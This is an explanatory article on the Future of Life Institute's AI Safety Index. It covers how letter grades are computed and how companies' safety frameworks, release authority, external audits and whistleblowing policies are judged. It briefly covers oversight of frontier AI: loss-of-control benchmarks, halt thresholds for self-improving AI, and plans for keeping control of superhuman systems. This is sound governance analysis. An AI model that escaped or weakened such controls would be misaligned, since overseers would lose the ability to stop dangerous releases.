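# The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: how it grades companies' safety frameworks and governance

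## What is the AI Safety Index, and how is a grade made?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on reducing extreme risks from new technologies, publishes it about twice a year. FLI gathers the evidence, then a panel of outside experts reads it and gives each company letter grades on the American school scale, from A+ to F.

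FLI is also a campaigning organisation. In March 2023 it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories paused. With the Index, FLI puts milder pressure on the same companies, hoping that public comparison will give them a reason to improve.

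The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the index. The first, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each later edition added one company. The summer 2025 edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), added DeepSeek, and the winter 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), added Alibaba Cloud. *AI Safety Index* (2026) added the French company Mistral.

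| Edition | Published | Companies | Reviewers | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Summer 2025 | July 2025 | 7 | 6 | 34 |
| Winter 2025 | December 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 |
| Summer 2026 | July 2026 | 9 | 7 | 37 |

Four people have sat on every panel: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, graded only the first edition. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, graded the first three. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for Winter 2025, and Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, joined for Summer 2026.

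FLI looks up the same indicators for every company. Each indicator is a single item of evidence, and the indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy and, since Summer 2026, safety incidents and military use. Existential Safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing, which FLI first called Transparency and Communication, covers what a company discloses and how it lobbies.

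The remaining domain is Safety Frameworks. A safety framework is a published document in which a company says which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's late 2024 framework, for instance, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that threshold would need stricter safeguards.

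At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies voluntarily pledged to write safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the pledge, they promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, apply advanced safeguards when risk is high, and state when they would pause development if they could not manage the risk. They also promised internal governance to enforce these commitments, and set the next summit, in Paris in 2025, as their deadline. All six companies in the index's first edition had signed the pledge, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework by December 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta and xAI had also done so by June 2026, while Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had not.

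### From evidence to a letter

FLI's staff start by collecting evidence on every indicator. Most of it is already public, including technical reports that accompany new models, research papers, policy documents, legislative testimony, benchmark results and press reports. For the Summer 2026 index, they stopped collecting on 3 June.

FLI also sends the companies a questionnaire about matters that are rarely public. The first one had 85 questions, and only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed FLI to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Companies that did not engage lost one grade step in Transparency and Communication. The two that answered got the highest grade in that domain, a C each, though xAI also earned credit for backing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. By Summer 2026 the survey had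 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, and answering it had become one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

All of this goes into a grading sheet for each domain. The sheet has a column for each company and rows for the indicators, along with links to sources, a note on why each indicator matters and a description of what each letter grade means. The Safety Frameworks sheet follows a scheme from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management and shared its own evidence with FLI. The sheet's four indicators are how a company identifies risks, how it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and who inside the company is responsible. In Summer 2026, FLI also set the companies' texts beside the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose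 AI and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but told reviewers to treat the code and laws as context, not as a marking scheme.

Each reviewer then gives a company one letter grade per domain. Indicators have no separate grades or fixed weights, so one reviewer may base the grade mainly on whether anyone can stop a launch, while another reading the same sheet gives more weight to vague thresholds. FLI tells reviewers to grade on an absolute scale, comparing each company with the description of each letter rather than with other companies. Reviewers mostly grade domains they know, and in December 2024 at least four reviewers graded each domain.

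Finally, FLI converts the letters to numbers, averages them within each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It publishes the averages and a selection of unattributed comments but keeps the individual grades confidential.

### The arithmetic

An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down the American grade-point scale: a C+ is 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7 and an F zero. In December 2024 Anthropic scored 2.67 for Risk Assessment, 2.83 for Current Harms, 1.67 for Safety Frameworks, 1.57 for Existential Safety, 2.42 for Governance and Accountability, and 1.63 for Transparency and Communication. Its overall score was therefore

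(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 12.79 / 6 ≈ 2.13

which is a C.

The Index rounds scores down when it converts them to letter grades. Anthropic's framework scored 1.67 and received a D+, because a C- starts at 1.7. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The Summer 2026 scorecard correctly shows the C, but the text accompanying the results mistakenly gives the grade as a C+.

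One reviewer can produce a change of that size. Suppose six people graded a domain. If one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its domain score would have risen by 0.17 and its overall score by about 0.03, and it would still have received a C+. Differences of a few hundredths between companies or editions therefore mean very little.

The averaging also hides large changes. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten, so a company that drops a full letter in one domain loses only about 0.17 points overall. If its safety frameworks grade fell from a B to an F, its overall score would drop by half a point. The domain grade is therefore a much better guide to changes in safety frameworks than the overall grade.

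### What an A requires

The domain grade depends on how FLI describes the letters, and for Safety Frameworks the description has changed a good deal.

| Grade | December 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Guarantees that risk stays socially acceptable; external enforcement reliably ensures compliance | Comprehensive on risks, thresholds, safeguards and governance; strong accountability and documentation |
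| B | Protects society with high confidence; robust external oversight | Covers the key risks, with defined thresholds and oversight; minor gaps |
| C | Probably protects society; external oversight encourages compliance | Basic outline; lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance |
| D | Might protect society, or is not yet published | Vague on risks and safeguards; governance poorly defined |
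| F | No plan for a framework, or one that cannot prevent unacceptable risk | No credible framework |

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 scale defined grades by outcomes. To give an A, a reviewer had to believe that the framework would keep the public safe and that someone outside the company could enforce it. A company cannot meet the second condition by writing a better document, because it cannot appoint its own regulator. Even a B required robust external oversight.

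The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grade descriptions no longer cover external enforcement or whether the framework would work. They concern what the document contains, so a company could in principle earn an A with a thorough text and a strong internal system of accountability. Reviewers can still require more, and the same edition advises OpenAI to make its thresholds externally enforceable. But a B from 2026 does not mean the same as a B from 2024, which makes grades harder to compare across editions.

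### Objections to the method

FLI wants governments to restrain the companies in the index, and it also chooses the indicators, compiles the evidence and picks the graders. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, invited the first panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an article on the Summer 2026 results, similarly cautions that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several prominent panel members share its worries.

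FLI responds that it selects reviewers from universities and nonprofits who have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. That addresses financial conflicts but not shared convictions, and FLI concedes that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". A better defence is that FLI publishes the grading sheets, with links, so sceptical readers can check the evidence and grade the companies themselves.

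Some of what the sheets contain is open to objection. In December 2024 FLI coloured some cells to mark the best or worst performer on an indicator, which is odd because reviewers were instructed not to grade companies relative to each other. And one of the Information Sharing indicators in Summer 2026 is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can thus lose credit for declining to join an FLI campaign, although this is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, and reviewers can ignore it.

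The evidence is a bigger problem. It consists mainly of what companies choose to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no means of checking it. FLI says it "must assume official reports are truthful", and calls that a significant limitation given the stakes. It also says it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about them. The Index leaves out some subjects that are relevant to safety, such as how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely publish the details. Investigative journalism fills some gaps, mostly where a company's misconduct has drawn reporters' attention.

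The difficulty is different for Safety Frameworks. Every reviewer can read the published document they are examining, but they cannot see whether the company follows it.

Relying on voluntary documents also puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, since more of their obligations come from the state. To offset this, FLI gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain. It lets each reviewer decide whether a draft regulation in China is a better or worse guide to behaviour than a voluntary promise in the United States.

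The scorecard also doesn't show how much the reviewers' grades varied, so a C that every reviewer agreed on looks the same as a C that averages an A with several Ds. Reviewers do disagree at times. In Summer 2026, some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Nobody outside FLI can say how far apart their grades were. FLI provides the letter descriptions to keep reviewers consistent, and acknowledges a tension between consistency and letting experts use their own judgment. Confidentiality may well make reviewers franker, but FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone, which would help readers know which differences between grades to take seriously.

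Mistral, which came last in Summer 2026 with a score of 0.33, told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Customers can download the parameters of Mistral's open-weight models, retrain the models and run them on their own machines. The company argues that this lets customers build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that there is also a risk in a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

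Mistral has a point about one of the Index's Current Harms indicators, which tracks whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model in ways that disable its safeguards. A company that releases its model's weights has little power to prevent that. The panel's reviewers had already criticised Meta in December 2024 for publishing the weights of its best models, saying that malicious users could easily remove the protections.

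Releasing model weights does not fully explain Mistral's result. The company got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. If the panel had given it an A in Current Harms, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.67, to about 1.0, which is a D. A company that releases its models' weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy and answer FLI's survey, but Mistral had done none of these.

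## Does the panel think safety frameworks bind the companies that write them?

The panel mostly thinks they do not. In Summer 2026 it gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The Future of Life Institute concluded from the reviews that the frameworks "have weak teeth". The other four companies have only signed shared pledges, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". In December 2024, according to the institute, the reviewers similarly thought the three frameworks then in existence had some effect, but not enough to protect the public.

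A framework binds a company if it can make the company do something it would rather not do, such as delay a profitable model. This requires that outsiders can tell when the company has exceeded its own limits, that someone has the power to stop the model, and that someone independent checks whether the company is following the framework. The company must also be unable to drop a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

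SaferAI, whose scheme FLI uses for this domain, has also scored twelve companies' frameworks itself, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the initial scores, two more checked them for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. The team read version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whereas the panel read version 3.2 in Summer 2026.

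### Could an outsider tell that a company had crossed its own line?

FLI tells reviewers to look for rules that require a company to have safeguard Z in place if risk indicator X reaches level Y. A precise rule might require that once a model passes a certain score on a test of weapons knowledge, no more than 1% of attempts to trick it into helping succeed. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set such a numerical limit for its safeguards against misuse.

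Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to security levels. RAND, a research institute, devised the levels, which reflect how capable a thief the company could keep out. A model that could greatly accelerate AI research calls for level 3, and one that could automate it calls for level 4. The panel liked this matching, but the framework describes the capabilities in words, not numbers, so Google DeepMind has to judge when a model has reached one.

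Some frameworks contain numbers, but often not where they would settle whether a company has broken a rule. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, which is close to the definition in California's AI law.

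These figures define how bad an outcome would have to be, but not how likely it may become before the company must act, and nobody can check a model against a death toll before release. Capability thresholds trigger the safeguards, and their wording is vague. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, covers capabilities that make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. Two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached it.

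xAI has the opposite problem. It sets numerical limits on benchmarks for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control, but it attaches no particular safeguard to them. An outsider could see that a model had failed and still not know what xAI had promised to do about it. Meta uses scores on hacking challenges to classify cyber risk, but discloses no thresholds at all for chemical and biological weapons.

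Better thresholds are possible. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Reaching it calls for a halt to development. Anthropic's late 2024 policy had a similar threshold, which the Future of Life Institute put in front of the first panel. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. Its threshold was two years of such growth in a single year:

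35 × 35 = 1,225, or roughly 1,000-fold

An outsider with the right data could check either threshold. The trouble is that much of the data sits inside the companies.

In December 2024 one expert asked for clearer thresholds and a more precise definition of catastrophe. The panel also found that no framework properly defined when a company would pause. One reviewer suggested that outside events and expert opinion should count as triggers, which would at least reduce reliance on companies' own tests. In Summer 2026 the panel still found thresholds "rarely quantitative", and the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

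### Who can stop a model?

Even a perfectly clear threshold does nothing unless somebody has the authority to act on it. The Summer 2026 grading sheet describes these arrangements:

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive, with a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions | Unclear, except that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions |
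| OpenAI | The leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | Nobody named; the board oversees compliance |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The panel's main complaint about OpenAI is that its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence on risk. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The group already had little independence under the version of the framework that the panel read in December 2024, in which the chief executive appointed its members and could disregard its advice.

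The criticism is fair, but it leaves out the board. OpenAI is the only one of the five whose framework clearly gives a board committee the power to reverse any release decision. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% each for that committee and for having the advisory group, but only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management. Executives' power to overrule the advisory group is less worrying if the board can reverse their decisions. But no framework can show whether OpenAI's board would do so with a major launch at stake.

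Anthropic's chief executive has the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The company then shares the decision with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. FLI could not tell whether either body can veto the decision, but both must approve it if the case for going ahead rests largely on how Anthropic's risks compare with its competitors'. It is odd that the policy's strongest check depends on the kind of argument made for releasing a model rather than on how dangerous the model is.

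The reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for "a lack of clear decision-making authority", and FLI says it remains unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives. Version 2.0 of the company's framework named three internal councils, but Stelling and colleagues point out that version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind may well have a sound procedure that it doesn't publish, but readers can't tell from the framework who is responsible for blocking a release.

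Meta names its Chief AI Officer as the person who oversees the whole process of testing models and reducing their risks, and who also approves their release. The panel objected that Meta's framework gives the board no power over release decisions.

xAI came off worst. The panel called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", because the company names no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. The framework also leaves xAI an exit: it says the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. That might sometimes be true. But if the company can invoke it whenever a model fails, the benchmark doesn't constrain anything.

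### Does anyone outside check?

In December 2024 several experts said that nobody could trust risk reporting under the frameworks without strong outside review. They thought Anthropic had gone furthest towards such review, but not far enough. The same is true of the Summer 2026 frameworks.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report on time and sent it to the right people without checking whether the report's conclusions were correct. The Future of Life Institute calls the review a positive change from earlier commitments. This seems to be a mistake, because its December 2024 grading sheet lists the same commitment in almost the same words.

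The RSP also provides for review of the substance of Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. In some cases, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full version, except for cuts Anthropic must make for legal reasons. The reviewer assesses the quality of the analysis, says where they disagree, and considers whether Anthropic was right to withhold material from the public.

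This outside review is a real check, but Anthropic requires it only when the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own officers, board or Trust judge whether the omissions are that serious.

None of the other four companies promises as much. OpenAI requires independent audits of its security controls for models at the High threshold, but these audits cover matters such as theft, not whether OpenAI has followed its framework. In its earlier framework, OpenAI went further and promised independent third-party audits of its risk evaluations. The panel found no audit arrangements in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

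The reviewers also seem to have distinguished between Anthropic's promises and its practice. Under Safety Frameworks they credited its commitments to outside review, but under Risk Assessment, when discussing the tests it actually runs on its models, they noted that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

Stelling and colleagues found little outside checking in the wider industry either. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what external evaluators publish. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on external audits, with 90%, because it committed to one every year. Anthropic scored 75%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

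Without audits, outsiders mainly catch breaches that happen in public. For instance, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. But if a company skipped an internal test or ignored a bad result, probably only its staff would know.

### Who can change the rules?

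A company can avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had a clear procedure for this in December 2024, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Summer 2026 sheet still lists the officer as proposing updates but no longer records who approves them, so a reviewer relying on it could not tell whether the board still had to approve changes.

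The sheet contains even less about the other companies. Meta makes its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for updates, under the Chief AI Officer. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and Stelling and colleagues found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" reviewing the changes. The sheet lists nobody who must approve a change at OpenAI or xAI.

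This is partly due to FLI's choice of indicators. The governance part of the sheet has rows for decision-making, advice, audit, oversight, culture and transparency, but none for how companies amend their frameworks. That omission is strange, given how much the panel cares about companies going back on their word. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats a protocol for updates as a standard part of such a policy.

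The Index records no outsider with the power to block a change at any of the five companies. The Trust came closest, but Anthropic only had to consult it. State laws require large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, but don't prevent those changes. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though not for breaking a rule the developer has already deleted.

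xAI shows how this can look from outside. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and the final version, published in August 2025, removed them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI had never formally adopted the draft, so this wasn't a breach, and the company may have had good reasons for the change. But the study found no clear justification for several ways in which xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, explained version 3 of the RSP at length. An explanation gives critics something to argue with, though it doesn't give them a vote.

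### Does SaferAI agree with the panel?

The panel broadly thinks that safety frameworks bind the companies that write them. The best comparison is with the panel's Winter 2025 grades for Safety Frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute published before Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Panel, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
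| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D+ |

SaferAI and the panel both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, and both found vague thresholds and weak oversight at almost every company. The median score across the twelve companies SaferAI rated was 18%. The agreement between SaferAI and the panel is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be, because FLI's reviewers use SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. If SaferAI has overlooked something important, such as the rules for amending a framework, the panel may well overlook it too.

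The panel placed Google DeepMind level with Anthropic, while SaferAI put it slightly below Meta. Stelling and colleagues say that Meta makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They add that other raters also consider evidence beyond the frameworks, such as safety research. That can explain a difference in overall grades, but the panel's Safety Frameworks grade is supposed to rest on the frameworks, and Google DeepMind came out well ahead of Meta on that grade too.

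The weighting probably explains some of the gap. Governance counts for a quarter of SaferAI's score, and Google DeepMind did very badly on it, but the panel's reviewers could give it less weight. Some reviewers may also have given Google DeepMind credit for its wider reputation.

### Is discretion defensible?

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some freedom. Nobody yet knows how to measure the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon, so a precise threshold may be wrong. Thresholds can also become outdated. For its 1,000-fold figure, Anthropic assumed that growth between 2018 and 2024 was a sensible benchmark for later years, and a company should be able to replace a benchmark that no longer works. Safeguards are also hard to specify for abilities that no model has yet. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this, and acknowledge that some changes that look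 like weakening may reflect lessons learned.

The panel focuses mainly on incentives. In December 2024, reviewers repeatedly said that companies without independent oversight had been unable to resist profit-driven pressure to cut corners on safety. A company is most likely to use its discretion when a valuable model is ready and a test result is ambiguous, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to want a fixed rule. FLI likewise argues in the grading sheet that clear tripwires prevent improvised decisions under pressure.

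The case for discretion is much stronger for thresholds than for governance. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score on SaferAI's criteria if it copied the best existing provision on each one. For setting risk limits and thresholds, it would get only 28%, against a median of 17%. No company has worked out how to do this well, so immature science is a plausible excuse. For governance, it would get 75%, against a median of 20%. Good governance provisions already exist, but most companies haven't adopted them. Google DeepMind and xAI, for example, could say who can halt a launch without waiting for better science.

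Some of the best governance provisions come from companies such as G42, Microsoft and the South Korean firm Naver, which were not building the most capable models. The study acknowledges that strict promises may be easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out. But not all of the best provisions come from such companies. SaferAI gave Anthropic the top mark for a dedicated risk officer, and OpenAI shared the top mark for a board committee that can reverse a decision.

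## How accountable does the panel find the companies?

The panel finds most of the companies barely accountable. In the Summer 2026 index, Anthropic got a B for Governance and Accountability and OpenAI got a C. None of the other seven got above a C-, and four of them failed.

In this domain, the Future of Life Institute asks whether a company's structure and daily operations "prioritize meaningful accountability" for the effects of its AI. It considers who controls the company and what happens to employees who object. A safety framework can give a board committee the power to stop a launch, but that power is of little use if the committee's members depend on people who want the launch to go ahead.

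The domain has four indicators. One is the company's structure and mandate, which covers its legal form, its ownership and any binding duty that lets it put safety before profit. The other three are whether outsiders can read the company's whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated employees who reported wrongdoing or danger.

In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used ten indicators, including the board, internal review, commercial partnerships, military work and compliance with public commitments. This meant the first panel could read that Mark Zuckerberg controlled 61.1% of the votes at Meta and that Elon Musk was xAI's only director. FLI gave less detail in Summer 2026, when it described Meta's structure only as "For-profit company".

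Dropping the indicator on public commitments matters more. The Future of Life Institute had used it to record OpenAI's pledge of a share of its computing power to Superalignment, a team working on how to control future AI systems. The team's two leaders left in 2024, one complaining that OpenAI's leadership had denied the team computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Information Sharing still has an indicator for the Seoul pledge to write safety frameworks, but no indicator now covers broken promises in general.

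### The grades

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | D+ | C- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | D | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D- | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | C- | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D+ | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |

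Anthropic's A- is the highest grade any company has received in this domain. In that edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also counted lobbying on AI safety laws in this domain, and Anthropic has opposed such laws less than its rivals. FLI then moved lobbying to Information Sharing, and Anthropic's governance score fell to 2.82, at least 0.88 below an A-. Between the two scores, FLI recorded no change in Anthropic's structure and no new dispute with a whistleblower. The new list of indicators and the larger panel probably explain more of the drop than anything Anthropic did.

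The standards for each letter grade also became less demanding, as they did in Safety Frameworks. In December 2024, a B required governance that would "fully ensure the company prioritizes public safety". By Summer 2026, it required defined roles and accountability measures but allowed minor gaps. This change may explain part of Anthropic's rise from a C+ to a B.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they used the same four indicators. From one edition to the next, Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy and Meta answered FLI's survey for the first time, and both companies' grades rose. xAI stopped answering the survey, and its grade fell. This suggests that the grade depends on disclosure as well as conduct. But grades also fell for OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, without any recorded drop in their disclosure.

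### Can a company's structure protect safety from its investors?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. In December 2024, reviewers noted the "considerable care" Anthropic's founders had put into this structure and thought it made the company more likely to prioritise safety.

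According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement, and the required majority grows as the Trust gains power. FLI reused its Summer 2025 entry on Anthropic in Summer 2026, and the entry doesn't give the number of directors the Trust has chosen. That number would help show whether the Trust controls the board in practice.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation free of the nonprofit's control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and holds a stake that OpenAI valued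 at about $130 billion.

The panel's view of OpenAI improved. In December 2024, reviewers praised its original nonprofit structure but worried about the plan to change it and the loss of safety teams. A year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer called the final structure "not optimal" but "far better than expected". The reviewer was partly comparing it with the abandoned plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control.

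OpenAI's nonprofit board has had formal control before and been unable to enforce its decision. In November 2023 it used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Whether or not it was right to fire him, he was back within days and several directors were leaving. An independent investigation later found that his conduct had not required his removal.

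xAI shows how easily a company can drop a legal form. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it. The December 2024 panel still described xAI as a public benefit corporation, and the company continued to claim the status in court until May 2025. The news came out after the Summer 2025 panel had finished grading, which may help explain xAI's fall from a C- to a D in the next edition. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI.

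Google DeepMind and Meta have no comparable structure. The Future of Life Institute noted that DeepMind had sought more independence from Google but failed to get it in 2021. In December 2024, reviewers credited DeepMind for its framework and stated mission but thought Alphabet's need for profit limited DeepMind's freedom to put safety first.

### Why have only two companies published a whistleblowing policy?

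Outsiders need to read a company's whistleblowing policy to tell whether staff could safely report a skipped test or a hidden result. By Summer 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. OpenAI published first, but only after press reports exposed agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. Anthropic promised in 2025 to publish its policy and had done so by early 2026.

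The other companies probably haven't published their whistleblowing policies mainly because nobody requires them to. California and Illinois require large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel, but the provisions that the Future of Life Institute lists do not require a public policy. The EU's code of practice gives publishing the policy on a company's website as one example of a healthy risk culture. China has no framework for protecting AI safety whistleblowers. Publishing a policy also invites criticism, since journalists and future employees can look for restrictive terms.

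Some of the other companies have a whistleblowing policy but keep the text private. Meta's code of conduct mentions a policy that outsiders cannot access, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. Google described its policy in reply to FLI's survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of the Winter 2025 results, called the companies' survey replies a win for transparency. The replies help, but AI companies could disclose much more, as Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen do by publishing annual whistleblowing statistics.

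FLI scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It groups the points into five areas and averages the areas. These are the results for the companies that scored at least 1:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
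| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all got full marks for protecting employees who report a breach of the company's safety framework. They did much worse on what happens after a report. None of them promises to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation, and none has an outside body certify its system.

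Google's 9 for AI-specific provisions looks like a mistake, because the Future of Life Institute gave it 10 on all four points in that area. Correcting it would raise Google's average to about 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic. But Google's marks are based largely on its own description of a document that nobody outside the company can read. Anthropic's zero for giving whistleblowers feedback within three months can also mislead, because California's law already requires monthly updates for the employees it covers.

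### Do the companies treat whistleblowers as their policies promise?

In Summer 2026 reviewers said that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Meta was the worst case. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote the memoir *Careless People*, Meta argued that she had broken the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and won an emergency arbitration ruling. The ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her lawyer says it also stops him from promoting the book.

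In an earlier case, the US National Labor Relations Board found the terms of some of Meta's severance agreements unlawfully broad, a ruling Meta disputed. Neither case is about AI safety, but an AI researcher leaving Meta could reasonably conclude that the company enforces these agreements.

Meta's policy was already bad on this point, although the panel treats the problem as a gap between a decent policy and bad conduct. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta zero on whether its policy exempts safety reports from non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, while Anthropic and Google got 9 and OpenAI got 7. Readers could have anticipated the problem from that zero, which Meta's average of 4.7 obscures.

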